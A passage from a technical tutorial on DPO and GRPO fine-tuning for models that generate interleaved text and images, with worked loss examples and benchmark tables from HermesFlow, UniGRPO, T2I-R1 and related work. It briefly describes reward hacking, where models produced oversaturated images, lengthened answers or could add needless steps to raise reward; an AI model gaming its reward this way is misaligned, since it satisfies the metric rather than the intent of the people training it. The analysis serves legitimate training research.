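One remedy is to label text and pictures separately and give each its own loss. In the example, A would win on text, with a loss of 0.554, and B would win on pictures, with a loss of 0.598. *MCM-DPO* (2025) does something similar for a model that writes descriptions of online images. It combines separate preference pairs for the response, the image and the surrounding context in one objective.

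However, splitting an existing pair in this way weakens the derivation, because $Z$ cancels only if the two candidates follow the same context. Here, A's pictures follow A's text and B's pictures follow B's, so a picture might seem better or worse partly because of the text before it.

Pairs that differ in only one part avoid this problem. The developer keeps a recipe up to the fourth step, generates several versions of the fourth picture and has someone choose the best and worst. The shared text and earlier pictures cancel exactly, so the loss depends only on the new picture. The stored answers should end at that picture, because even identical later text would have different probabilities after different pictures. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a related approach for input pictures, which varies the picture and keeps the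 written response fixed.

Such pairs are also easier to label, since the annotator only has to decide which picture shows florets. But the model doesn't learn from them where to put pictures or how many to make, so the developer still needs some pairs of complete answers.

The third option is to reduce the weight of the image terms. If the recipes have the token counts given above, the text difference of +3 is 0.0075 per token and the image difference of −2 is only −0.0003 per token, so dividing each sum by its length would make the loss depend almost entirely on the text. A lower image weight reduces the harm from a wrong picture label but doesn't correct the label, and the weighted loss no longer matches the original reward objective exactly.

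Rao and Rachuri tested length-based weights of about 0.92 for question answering and 0.08 for image generation. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on question-answering pairs alone raised its score from 2.49 to 2.75 on a scale of 0 to 6. Adding the image pairs with equal weight removed that gain. The length-based weights and two similar schemes restored only 0.01 to 0.04 points, too little to distinguish from chance. In the smaller model, all three schemes harmed image generation more than equal weights did. These results are poor evidence for relying on weighting, though it is easy to try.

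### HermesFlow's matched pairs

*HermesFlow* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the same 5,000 captioned pictures to build separate preference pairs for image understanding and image generation. It tuned Show-o, a unified model with 1.3 billion parameters, and used no human labels.

For understanding, Show-o wrote several captions for each picture. The caption closest in meaning to the original became the preferred answer, and the least similar became the rejected one. For generation, Show-o drew several pictures from the original caption and then answered questions about each one. The picture with the most correct answers was preferred and the one with the fewest was rejected, provided the preferred picture scored above 60%. After each round, the tuned model produced new candidates. If the best new candidate beat the previous preferred one, the two formed the next pair. Otherwise, the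 new candidate was paired with the previous rejected one.

The table compares training on both kinds of pair with training on either kind alone. POPE tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in a picture, and MMMU is the test of college-level questions mentioned earlier. GenEval checks the number, colour and position of objects in pictures made from short prompts, and DPG-Bench uses long prompts.

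| Training | POPE | MMMU | GenEval | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | 27.4 | 0.53 | 67.48 |
| Understanding pairs only | 80.8 | 27.8 | 0.58 | 67.88 |
| Generation pairs only | 80.5 | 27.5 | 0.70 | 70.03 |
| Both, one round | 81.1 | 28.0 | 0.68 | 70.19 |
| Both, three rounds | 81.4 | 28.3 | 0.69 | 70.22 |

Image generation improved mostly because of the generation pairs. Training on both generation and understanding pairs gave the best understanding scores, but by margins too small to trust without repeated runs. The clearest result is that neither kind of pair harmed the ability it wasn't meant to train. In a separate test, the gap between Show-o's understanding and generation scores shrank from 0.087 to 0.036, mainly because generation improved from 0.433 to 0.497.

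With too few candidate captions or pictures to choose from, the pairs became noisy and the tuned model did worse than the original. Generation needed more candidates than understanding did. The model also judged its own pictures, so if it misread one while answering questions, the error could end up in the pairs.

The paper's main text multiplies the understanding margin by the generation margin inside a single DPO loss. Two wrong margins of −2 would then give the same low loss as two correct margins of +2. The product would also have no gradient at the start, when both margins are 0, so training could not begin. The paper's appendix starts from the sum of two ordinary DPO losses, which isn't equivalent to the product and has neither fault, so the sum is the version to use when copying the method.

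HermesFlow trains on captions and single pictures, never on answers that interleave text and pictures. Each preference pair contains only one kind of output, which avoids ambiguous labels, but the method can't teach a model to keep the pictures in a recipe consistent with each other.

### DPO and GRPO on the same prompts

*Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (Tong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with GRPO for generating images with Janus-Pro. The chain of thought (CoT) in the title is the sequence of image tokens, and the model writes no text before generating the image.

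Both methods used the same 5,600 prompts from T2I-CompBench, a benchmark whose detailed prompts combine several objects and attributes. The model generated four pictures per prompt, and a reward model scored them. DPO trained on the best and worst of the four, while GRPO used all four scores and generated new pictures during training. The team kept total computation about equal for both methods.

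They then tested the models on T2I-CompBench, whose prompts resemble the training prompts, and on GenEval, whose prompts are short and unlike those used in training. The reward models included UnifiedReward, as well as HPS and ImageReward, which were trained on human rankings of images. One run used T2I-CompBench's own scoring tools as the reward. Both benchmarks are scored out of 100 here.

| Source of the reward | Familiar prompts: DPO | Familiar prompts: GRPO | Unfamiliar prompts: DPO | Unfamiliar prompts: GRPO |
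|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 38.6 | 38.6 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| HPS | 53.9 | 50.5 | 77.3 | 79.2 |
| ImageReward | 55.7 | 49.8 | 77.7 | 79.3 |
| UnifiedReward | 53.9 | 48.0 | 80.0 | 81.0 |
| Benchmark's own tools | 57.8 | 50.0 | 78.9 | 79.4 |

DPO did better on familiar prompts with every reward, including a fifth that the team tested only on those prompts. Its lead ranged from 2.0 to 7.8 points and averaged 5.0. The paper gives an average of 11.53%, which seems to be a relative gain. GRPO did better on unfamiliar prompts, but by only 0.6 to 1.9 points, with an average of 1.25. Tuning with DPO on HPS or ImageReward made the model slightly worse on unfamiliar prompts.

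The choice of reward model mattered about as much as the choice of method. On unfamiliar prompts, DPO's scores varied by 2.7 points across the rewards and GRPO's by 1.8. Tong and colleagues also tested the three learned reward models separately by having each pick the best of four pictures for every GenEval prompt. UnifiedReward did best, then ImageReward, then HPS, and the models tuned with them ranked in the same order under both methods. Three reward models are too few to establish a rule, but the result supports running a best-of-N test before using a reward model to label pairs. Best-of-four selection with UnifiedReward scored 84.5, higher than either tuned model, but it requires generating four pictures for every request.

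GRPO's advantage on unfamiliar prompts also depended on the amount of data. With HPS as the reward, when the team tripled the number of prompts by adding new ones of the same kinds, written by GPT-4o, DPO's GenEval score rose to 79.3 while GRPO's fell to 78.2, putting DPO ahead. DPO probably fits its training prompts more closely, which hurts most when those prompts cover a narrow range. A developer tuning on recipes should therefore also test the model on travel guides and stories, and include them in the preference pairs if the model has to produce them.

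### When to use DPO

DPO makes most sense when a developer already has good labels, especially human ones, and lacks the compute to generate and score new answers throughout training. This is especially true for interleaved answers, because each one may contain thousands of image tokens. In Tong and colleagues' comparison, a full run with HPS took about three hours on eight A100 processors with either DPO or GRPO. For DPO, generating the images took 1.5 hours, scoring them took 0.8 and training took 0.7. If the pairs had already been available, DPO would have taken less than a quarter as long as GRPO.

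Training on denoising errors, as Diffusion-DPO does, can take much longer. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 23 A100-hours, about a tenth of the time Diffusion-DPO needed. Diffusion-DPO therefore takes roughly 230 A100-hours for a fairly small model.

There is little evidence that DPO improves interleaved answers in particular. In Ji and colleagues' trial, DPO barely raised Chameleon's score. Their open-source software, Align-Anything, supports DPO for models that take in and produce both text and images, so a developer can run a small trial without writing the training code.

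### How failures show

A loss that stays near 0.693 means the model has hardly learned to separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones. Rao and Rachuri's image-only run ended at 0.691 after 1,000 steps, and picture quality did not improve. They blame the image tokens, arguing that quality depends on all 576 tokens together and that individual tokens barely differ between good and bad pictures. But Tong and colleagues also used DPO on Janus-Pro and obtained large gains, with 5,600 pairs where Rao and Rachuri had at most 288. Rao and Rachuri's main image pairs also matched real photographs with the model's own pictures, so the preferred pictures were not ones the model would have produced. The poor result is more likely to have come from too few pairs, or unsuitable ones, than from the image tokens.

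A falling loss can also mislead, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-ratios. Suppose the preferred answer's log-ratio falls to −5 and the rejected answer's to −25. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss drops to 0.127, although the model has become less likely to give the preferred answer. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) describes the same failure in image generators, where the denoising error can rise on both pictures while the margin grows. It scales down the rejected picture's gradient whenever that gradient would make the preferred picture worse. *PrefPI* (2026) had the same problem with its Diffusion-DPO baseline, and limited how far training could raise the error on rejected samples.

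The developer should log four log-ratios instead of one margin, with separate values for the text and images in the preferred and rejected answers. For images generated by flow matching, the change in denoising error replaces the image log-ratio. If the log-ratios for the preferred answers keep falling, the usual responses are to lower the learning rate, raise $\beta$ or add a supervised loss on those answers. If only the image values move in the wrong direction, the developer should inspect the image labels before changing any weights.

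Some failures appear only in generated answers. In Rao and Rachuri's question-answering run, responses grew by an average of 9.4 words, and this added length accounted for about 42% of the improvement. When answers interleave text and images, the developer should also check whether the number of images has grown.

Choosing more extreme pairs can also hurt performance. When Tong and colleagues picked the best and worst of 16 pictures instead of four, DPO's score fell from 53.9 to 52.9 on familiar prompts and from 77.3 to 75.3 on unfamiliar ones. A larger pool is more likely to include a picture that the reward model scores too highly. On the familiar prompts, eight candidates worked better than four or 16.

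If the tuned model starts making mistakes that the stored pairs don't contain, the developer can generate new answers, label them and run DPO again with the tuned model as the new reference. Tong and colleagues ran three additional rounds this way. The first two raised the GenEval score from 77.3 to 78.2, but the third lowered it to 77.5 and added only 0.1 points on familiar prompts.

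## Reinforcement learning when images are tokens

GRPO has the model generate new answers throughout training, whereas DPO can rely on stored preference pairs. If the model represents images as tokens, GRPO's formula for text also applies to a whole answer that interleaves text and images.

### The objective, term by term

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a way to train a language model on mathematics problems. For each request $x$, the model generates a group of $G$ answers. A reward model or an automatic check gives answer $i$ a reward $r_i$, and the training procedure converts the rewards into advantages:

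$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

PPO, the older method, uses a second network to estimate what reward to expect, and that network is typically about as large as the model itself. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation. Training then maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big]-\beta D_{i,t}\Big)\right]$$

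$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{p_\theta}{p_{\text{old}}}, \qquad D_{i,t} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{p_\theta} - \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{p_\theta} - 1$$

Here $p_\theta$, $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities of token $t$ of answer $i$, given everything before it, under three copies of the model: the one in training, the one that generated the current group, and the frozen reference model. Dividing by the answer's length $|y_i|$ makes a long answer count as much as a short one.

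The ratio $\rho$ measures how much a token's probability has changed since the model generated the group. If the advantage is positive, raising the probability increases the objective only until the ratio reaches $1+\varepsilon$. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability increases the objective only until the ratio reaches $1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, these limits are 12% and 8% for a token that had a 10% chance. Clipping matters when a developer uses the same group for several updates. *DeepSeekMath* describes a run with only one update per batch, in which the ratio was still 1 and clipping had no effect.

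The penalty $D$ is zero when the model in training and the reference model give a token the same probability, and positive otherwise. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 20% and the model in training gives it 10%, $D$ is about 0.31. *DeepSeekMath* set the strength of the penalty, $\beta$, to 0.04 and used groups of 64 answers.

In an interleaved answer, token $t$ may be part of a word, a marker that opens a picture, or an image token. The same formula applies to all three, and every token in the answer gets the same advantage. Some tokenizers store several codes at each position of a picture, in which case each code has its own ratio. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes a model with eight codes per position and adds up their clipped terms with adjustable weights.

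### What a single total teaches

Suppose a model writes four illustrated steak recipes for the same request, and three rewards score the text, the images and the format. The scores for the first two recipes come from an illustration in *Towards Unified Multimodal Interleaved Generation via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2025), and those for the other two are made up to complete the group.

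| Answer | Text | Images | Format | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 2.29 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 1.71 | −1.39 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 2.00 | −0.42 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 1.26 |

The mean total is 2.125 and the standard deviation is 0.298. Answer 2 has the best text and images, but it comes last because it omits the closing marker for one image. With the marker, it would have totalled 2.71 and come first.

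Ranking the answer last may be right, since software might not be able to display it. But the advantage of −1.39 applies to every token in the answer. If the answer has 80 text tokens and two images of 256 tokens each, training lowers the probability of nearly 600 tokens to correct one mistake.

The three rewards have equal weight in the total, but the format reward largely decides the ranking because its scores vary more. Their standard deviation across the group is 0.43, compared with 0.13 for both text and images.

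*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes another way that adding up rewards loses information. With two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards, totals of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, although the better answer passed both checks in the second case. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that the advantages depend only on the totals, so trading one reward for another has no effect on training if the totals stay the same.

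Liu and colleagues' remedy is to normalise each reward separately across the group, add the results, and rescale the totals across the batch. This worked better than ordinary GRPO in their experiments, which covered only text tasks (tool use, mathematics and programming). In the steak example, though, it would make the badly formatted Answer 2 more probable, unless the developer gave the format reward about one and a half times the weight of each of the others. With equal weights, that answer would get 1.26 for its text, 1.29 for its images and −1.73 for its format, a total of 0.82.

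A developer can instead apply each advantage only to the tokens it concerns. *From "What" to "How"* (2026) does this with a model that writes a description and then draws one picture from it, using one advantage for the text tokens and another for the image tokens. For answer 2, the text and the pictures would both become more probable, and a format advantage applied only to the markers would correct the mistake. The parts are not entirely separable, since vague text may cause the picture that follows it to score badly.

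### Rewarding each step

Even when text and images are treated separately, all the images in an answer still share one advantage. As a result, one wrong image lowers the advantage for the good ones, and learning remains slow for long answers.

Process rewards show which picture was at fault by scoring each step. In the scheme that *DeepSeekMath* describes and Nie and colleagues adopt, a process reward model scores every step of every answer in the group. The training procedure normalises these scores using the mean and standard deviation of all of them together. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones:

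$$A_{i,t} = \sum_{j:\ \text{step } j \text{ ends at or after } t} \tilde r_{i,j}$$

Take two recipes with three illustrated steps each, where the second step of recipe A shows chicken.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: score | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| A: normalised score | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| A: advantage of the step's tokens | 0 | −1 | 1 | |
| B: score | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
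| B: advantage of the step's tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

If each recipe received only one final reward, equal to its total, both would have an advantage of zero and the model would learn nothing from them. With process rewards, the model learns to avoid the chicken and to produce more steps like A's third one. A's first step gets no credit despite its good score, because the formula also counts the scores of later steps towards it. This is reasonable when later pictures build on earlier ones, but here it penalises a step with nothing wrong in it.

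The sum also depends on the number of steps. Every step that scores above average increases the advantage of everything before it, so a model could learn to add unnecessary illustrated steps. A developer who uses this formula should track how many pictures the answers contain.

*DeepSeekMath* found that scoring each step of a solution worked better than giving one reward at the end on two mathematics benchmarks. It also notes that step labels contain errors, citing an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a carefully annotated set of mathematical solutions, are wrong. Judging whether a picture suits its place in a recipe is probably no easier than judging a step in a mathematical solution.

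Process rewards for interleaved output are still rare. *Bridging Interleaved Multi-Modal Reasoning as a Unified Decision Process* combines a final reward with one for the intermediate pictures a model draws while working out an answer. *UniGRPO* lists process rewards as future work and proposes checking the model's written reasoning before it generates the picture.

### GRPO on whole interleaved answers

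Nie and colleagues apply all of this to interleaved answers. They started from the 7-billion-parameter version of VILA-U, which can describe pictures and generate them but could not alternate the two. To get usable samples for GRPO, they first ran a warm-up stage of supervised tuning on three kinds of data:

- 0.3 million interleaved examples from ActivityNet, GenHowTo and OpenStory++, which contain captioned video frames of activities, of objects before and after an action, and of stories
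- 1 million examples of image understanding
- 1 million examples of generating an image from text

The second and third kinds were included to preserve VILA-U's existing abilities. The paper presents the method as a way to avoid large interleaved datasets, but 0.3 million examples is about the size of the dataset used to train DuoGen to write interleaved conversations.

GRPO training then ran for 3,000 steps on 100,000 examples from the same sources. The model generated four answers per request, with 256-by-256-pixel images. A vision-language model trained as a critic scored the text for relevance and coherence. ImageReward scored the images for quality and fit with the text, and a format reward checked that markers correctly separated text from images. The total reward was the unweighted sum of these three scores, as in the steak example. Process rewards supplied scores for individual steps.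 The printed objective omits the penalty for diverging from the reference model, but the paper's diagram and experiments show that the team used one.

The team tested the model on MMIE, which has 20,000 questions that combine text and images, and on InterleavedBench, which has 815 requests across ten use cases. The table shows the results as they added one reward at a time.

| Training | MMIE | InterleavedBench |
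|---|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 53.31 | 1.97 |
| GRPO with the format reward | 53.56 | 2.05 |
| Plus the text reward | 54.62 | 2.30 |
| Plus the image reward | 57.83 | 2.79 |
| Plus process rewards | 59.50 | 3.13 |

Before the warm-up, VILA-U produced no valid answers to MMIE and scored 0.51 on InterleavedBench, where some requests need no pictures. After the warm-up, it was still behind Anole, an earlier open model for interleaved output that scored 55.22 on MMIE, but GRPO training moved it ahead. The training requests came from neither benchmark, so the gain is better evidence of improvement than a gain on familiar prompts would be.

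The image reward added the most, 3.21 points on MMIE (the paper's text gives 3.01). The format reward added almost nothing, probably because the warm-up had already taught the format. Nie and colleagues call the warm-up essential for switching reliably between text and images, but they report no run without it. They added the rewards in only one order, so the table doesn't show how much process rewards would help without the other three.

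The penalty and the group size mattered more than most of the rewards:

| Penalty | Answers per group | MMIE | InterleavedBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2 | 53.04 | 1.72 |
| Yes | 2 | 55.14 | 2.27 |
| Yes | 4 | 59.50 | 3.13 |

Without the penalty, the model ended up worse than it was after the warm-up. The team tested this only with groups of two, where the penalty is probably needed most. In a group of two, one answer always gets a positive advantage and the other an equal negative one, however close their scores, so a meaningless difference of 0.01 moves the model as much as a clear difference of 1. Groups of four reduce this problem because the advantages then reflect the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, but four nearly equal scores still produce advantages as large as four widely spread ones. Groups of four also give the model twice as many answers to learn from, so the comparison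 doesn't isolate the effect of better advantages. The team lacked the computing power to try larger groups, since every sample requires generating both text and images, and groups of four already took 32 A100 GPUs.

In another comparison, replacing ImageReward with a CLIP score lowered the results to 56.94 and 2.58. A smaller run with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that works on a compressed model, reached 57.27 and 2.87. This run achieved most of the improvement, so a developer with little hardware could start with QLoRA.

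The paper reports that some pictures show things the text doesn't support, and that others don't match the style of the picture the user supplied. The second failure is unsurprising because ImageReward scores a picture against text, not against other pictures. Each picture in a step-by-step sequence could therefore get full marks even if the cut of steak changed from one step to the next.

Nie and colleagues also report that their training barely improved general image understanding or the generation of single images. They think the base model sets the limit, and that GRPO mainly teaches the model to match text and pictures better. *DeepSeekMath* found something similar in mathematics. When the model answered the same question many times, its most common answer was right more often after GRPO, but the chance that at least one answer was right did not improve. If this holds for pictures, GRPO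 can help a model draw florets correctly more often if it sometimes does so already, but a model that never does needs better examples or a better base model.

### Rewarding text through the picture

Most other work on token models trains them on simpler tasks than producing an interleaved answer. *T2I-R1* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) and *Thinking-while-Generating* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) train models to write notes that help them draw one picture. *LongCat-Next*, from the Chinese company Meituan, trains text answers and pictures as separate tasks.

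| Project | Base model | What the model generates in training | What the reward scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | VILA-U, 7 billion parameters | Alternating text and pictures | Text, pictures, format and steps |
| Jiang and colleagues | Janus-Pro-7B | A written plan, then one picture | The finished picture |
| Guo and colleagues | Janus-Pro-7B | Notes written between parts of one picture | The finished picture |
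| *LongCat-Next* | LongCat-Flash-Lite, 68.5 billion parameters | Either text about an image or a picture | Each task separately |

Janus-Pro can't start an image on its own, so in T2I-R1 the model first writes a plan, and the software then adds the token that starts the image. If the prompt asks for the flower grown in the country where Amsterdam is, the plan identifies the flower as a tulip. The reward comes from several models that score the image but not the plan, and the resulting advantage applies to the tokens of both.

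Jiang and colleagues compared training only the plan, only the image tokens, and both. The colour accuracy scores come from T2I-CompBench, and the cultural knowledge scores come from WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require the model to infer what to draw. The last column shows how much the pictures for one prompt vary.

| What GRPO trained | Colour | Cultural knowledge | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
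| Nothing | 63.6 | 30 | 6.98 |
| The plan | 80.8 | 49 | 8.18 |
| The image tokens | 77.5 | 35 | 6.26 |
| Both | 81.3 | 56 | 8.20 |

Most of the gain in knowledge came from training the plan, which shows that a reward on the picture can teach a model to write more useful text. Training only the image tokens made the pictures for each prompt more alike. GRPO learns from differences within a group, so it has less to learn from as the pictures converge.

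Guo and colleagues interleave text and image more closely. Their model divides a picture into an upper, a middle and a lower part, and writes a note before drawing each one. It can also criticise a part and redraw it once. A single reward for the finished picture applies to every note, drawing and criticism, up to nine passes. Training all the passes together raised colour accuracy from 74.6 to 82.5 and spatial accuracy from 27.0 to 34.1. Training only the drawing passes gave 80.1 and 32.5, and training only the notes and criticisms gave 78.4 and 30.9. The training prompts came from the same benchmark as the test, so the gains may be smaller on other kinds of request. The division into three parts is fixed because current models could not reliably choose their own.

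In both projects the text is only a means to a better picture. But a recipe's text must itself be correct, and a reward on the picture doesn't measure that. If the model writes that a steak should go straight from grill to plate without resting, and draws an attractive sliced steak, the reward makes the bad advice more probable. *UniGRPO* has the same weakness, since a good picture can follow from faulty reasoning. Interleaved answers need a reward on the text itself, which Nie and colleagues include in their training.

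The two projects also show why one image reward is not enough. When Jiang and colleagues used a model that answers questions about the picture as the only reward, the tuned model scored about as well on benchmarks as the final version, which was trained on three rewards. But people rated the single-reward model's pictures 0.22 for visual quality, compared with 2.06 for the final version. Guo and colleagues found the opposite problem when they used only the preference model HPS, which lowered spatial accuracy from 27.0 to 20.7.

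Adding rewards does not always help. Both teams tried the same fourth reward, a vision-language model trained to detect whether a picture matches its prompt. It raised the spatial accuracy of Guo and colleagues' model from 30.1 to 34.1 but lowered that of Jiang and colleagues' model from 33.8 to 28.0. A mixture of rewards that worked with one training procedure therefore needs testing again with another.

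### Separate tasks and unstable training

LongCat-Next uses GRPO on two tasks, answering questions about images and generating images from text. Four kinds of reward score the generated images:

- detected objects, with their number, colour, position and other attributes
- lettering, which a text-recognition model reads and compares with the requested words
- a vision-language model's judgment of whether the picture matches the prompt
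- visual quality and human preference, from HPS, UnifiedReward and an aesthetic scorer

The published comparison of scores before and after GRPO comes from a version built on Qwen-7B, not from the released model. GRPO training used about 30,000 examples for understanding and 40,000 for generation. The GenEval score rose from 83.9 to 87.3, with counting up from 71.3 to 78.8 and positions from 74.8 to 81.5. Most understanding scores also rose, including MMMU from 64.2 to 66.5. Before training on understanding, the team had the model answer each question four times and removed questions it always got right or always got wrong, because these produce groups in which every advantage is zero.

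Training on separate tasks mostly avoids the problem of deciding which part of an answer earned the reward, but it doesn't train text and pictures to agree. *Emu3.5* argues that skill at generating and editing single pictures carries over to illustrated stories and guides. That may be true of picture quality, but no reward in LongCat-Next's training would penalize a recipe whose fifth picture contradicts its second step. LongCat-Next's developers list interleaved generation as future work.

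Their most useful finding for anyone running GRPO explains why the model began to produce garbled text in the understanding task. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, because of hardware or rounding. For most tokens the difference was about 0.001, but occasionally a token had a probability above 0.4 in the generating software and only 0.01 in the training software. Everything the model wrote after such a token became unreliable, and training on the result made garbled tokens more likely.

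Standard corrections that reweight samples only delayed the collapse. Interleaved answers contain thousands of tokens, so they offer many chances for a mismatch between a token's two probabilities. Corrections that average over a whole answer can miss one bad token among so many normal ones. The team instead discarded any answer in which a single token's two probabilities differed by more than a set threshold. They also discarded answers with unusually high entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

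Entropy can also fall too far, as the loss of variety in Jiang and colleagues' image-only run suggests. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes STAGE, a method that adds a reward for entropy to prevent this kind of collapse in models with image tokens. Developers should log entropy separately for text and image tokens, since a rise in text entropy that garbles the text and a fall in image entropy that makes pictures more alike could cancel out in one average. They should also log each reward separately, because the total can rise while the text score falls.

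## Reinforcement learning when images come from flow matching

GRPO raises the probability of the random choices that led to good outputs. A flow-matching model samples only its starting noise at random, and training can't make good noise more likely because the noise always comes from the same distribution. Each later step follows deterministically from the one before, so GRPO has no probabilities to adjust there.

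### Making each step a random draw

*Flow-GRPO* gets round this by adding randomness to the steps. Let $z_t$ be the mixture of noise and picture, $t$ the picture's share of it, and $v$ the velocity the model predicts. An ordinary step of length $\Delta$ is

$$z_{t+\Delta} = z_t + v\,\Delta$$

Flow-GRPO replaces it with

$$z_{t+\Delta} = z_t + v\,\Delta - \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2(1-t)}\,\hat n\,\Delta + \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta}\,\xi, \qquad \hat n = z_t - t\,v$$

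Here $\xi$ is fresh random noise, and $\sigma_t$ sets how much of it to add. The term $\hat n$ is the model's estimate of the noise already in the mixture. Each step removes a little extra old noise and adds new noise in its place. The two amounts balance, so with small steps the pictures keep the same overall distribution at every stage. (Many papers use $t$ for the share of noise instead, which changes how the formula looks but not what it does.)

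The next mixture now follows a bell curve centred on $\mu_\theta$, which is everything in the formula except the last term. Its log-probability is easy to compute:

$$\log p_\theta(z_{t+\Delta}\mid z_t) = -\frac{\lVert z_{t+\Delta}-\mu_\theta\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2\Delta} + \text{constant}$$

If one number in the compressed picture is 0.2 halfway through generation, the velocity is 1, the step length is 0.1 and $\sigma_t$ is 0.7, then the estimated noise is −0.3. The model draws the number's next value from a bell curve centred at about 0.315, with a standard deviation of about 0.22. If it draws 0.45 and the finished picture scores well, training moves the centre towards 0.45. Moving the centre to 0.33 would make that draw about 4% more probable. The log-probability of the whole step is the sum of the log-probabilities for all the numbers in the compressed picture.

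From here the procedure is ordinary GRPO. The ratio of new to old probability goes into the same clipped formula, which averages over denoising steps instead of tokens.

Computing gradients for every step of every picture would take too much memory, so developers train on only some steps. *UniGRPO* makes the steps in one continuous stretch random and trainable, and keeps the others deterministic. Huang and colleagues use 16 steps per picture when they train their model to reason before drawing, and make the first ten random. *CLEAR* records all 30 steps of a picture without gradients, then trains on one chosen at random. Because the objective is an average over steps, the gradient from one random step is correct on average, but noisier.

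### One reward for the reasoning and the picture

The most direct test of joint training comes from *UniGRPO*. The model receives a prompt, writes its reasoning and an expanded description, and then makes one picture. Choosing a word is one decision and taking a denoising step is another, and each depends on everything before it. A reward arrives only when the picture is finished, and the resulting advantage applies to every word and every trained denoising step. The two objectives are then added:

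$$J = J_{\text{text}} + \lambda J_{\text{image}}$$

The team set $\lambda$ to 1. Each part is already an average over its own decisions, so 200 words of reasoning don't outweigh ten denoising steps just because there are more of them. Huang and colleagues instead multiply the text objective by 0.2, and *CLEAR* multiplies the image objective by 0.3, so a developer should expect to tune this setting.

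The experiments started from BAGEL, which the team first tuned on its own supervised data because the original model followed instructions poorly. The reward model was a vision-language model, fine-tuned on user preferences to measure how well a picture fits its prompt. For evaluation, the team generated four pictures for each of 150 prompts and used another vision-language model to check them against a list of requirements. The table shows this text-alignment score and the GenEval score, both measured with written reasoning switched on.

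| Training | Text alignment | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original BAGEL | 0.7132 | 0.79 |
| Supervised tuning | 0.7769 | 0.82 |
| Then GRPO on the text only | 0.8078 | 0.88 |
| Then GRPO on the images only | 0.8208 | 0.86 |
| Then GRPO on both | 0.8381 | 0.90 |

Training the text and image parts together gave the best result on each test. Compared with supervised tuning, text-only training added 0.031 to the alignment score, image-only training added 0.044, and joint training added 0.061. The joint gain is about four fifths of the sum of the two separate gains, so the two kinds of training partly fix the same faults.

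The lead of 0.017 over image-only training is small for a test with 150 prompts. The alignment test also follows a scoring scheme from RewardDance, the project that supplied the reward model, so it may favour models trained on that reward. GenEval has no connection to RewardDance, so the agreement between the two tests is more convincing than either score alone.

Written reasoning lowered the score on GenEval's short prompts from 0.83 to 0.82 after supervised tuning, and from 0.88 to 0.86 after image-only training. The best score came when training also covered the text.

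However, the reward does not depend on that text, and the published examples show the effect. For a prompt about a boy holding a piece of wood while a girl draws on it, the model's reasoning is only that the scene is accurate and needs no changes. The useful detail is in the expanded description that follows.

The team also tried to avoid random steps altogether by using the denoising error as a stand-in for the picture's log-probability, much as Diffusion-DPO does. This worked when training covered only the images, with an alignment score of 0.8159, but training collapsed when the team combined it with GRPO on the text.

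### Training without classifier-free guidance

Image generators usually follow prompts better with classifier-free guidance. At each step, the network predicts one velocity with the prompt and another without it, and the software exaggerates the difference:

$$v = v_{\text{no prompt}} + w\,(v_{\text{prompt}} - v_{\text{no prompt}})$$

A weight $w$ above 1 pushes the picture further towards the prompt than the network's own prediction would, but it requires running the network twice at every step. When the picture depends on both text and an earlier picture, as in editing, each step takes at least three runs.

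The amount of computation grows quickly in reinforcement learning. A group of eight recipes, each with six pictures made in 40 steps, takes 1,920 network runs without guidance and 5,760 with guidance that uses three runs per step. The software must also keep separate versions of the context with and without each condition, and the gradient has to pass through all of them.

*UniGRPO* therefore drops guidance during training. The reward is already higher for pictures that match their prompts, so the team expects the model to learn some of what guidance would otherwise add. In a comparison on the original BAGEL, the model trained with guidance produced pictures with higher rewards during training. But when the team tested both models with guidance, the one trained without it did as well or better.

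This is good evidence that guidance is unnecessary in training, but every test in the comparison used guidance, so the results don't show that users can do without it. A developer who also wants to avoid the extra computation when generating images should test the tuned model with guidance off.

### Reward hacking and the penalty on velocity

*UniGRPO* reports that when training included no penalty for moving away from the reference model, the reward on held-out prompts rose and then fell, and the pictures became oversaturated, with unnatural textures. This reward hacking occurred because the reward model mainly scored whether a picture matched its prompt, so realistic colours had little effect on the reward. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists three main obstacles to using this kind of training in practice: fragile rewards, the difficulty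 of exploring so many possible pictures, and instability when rewards are rare.

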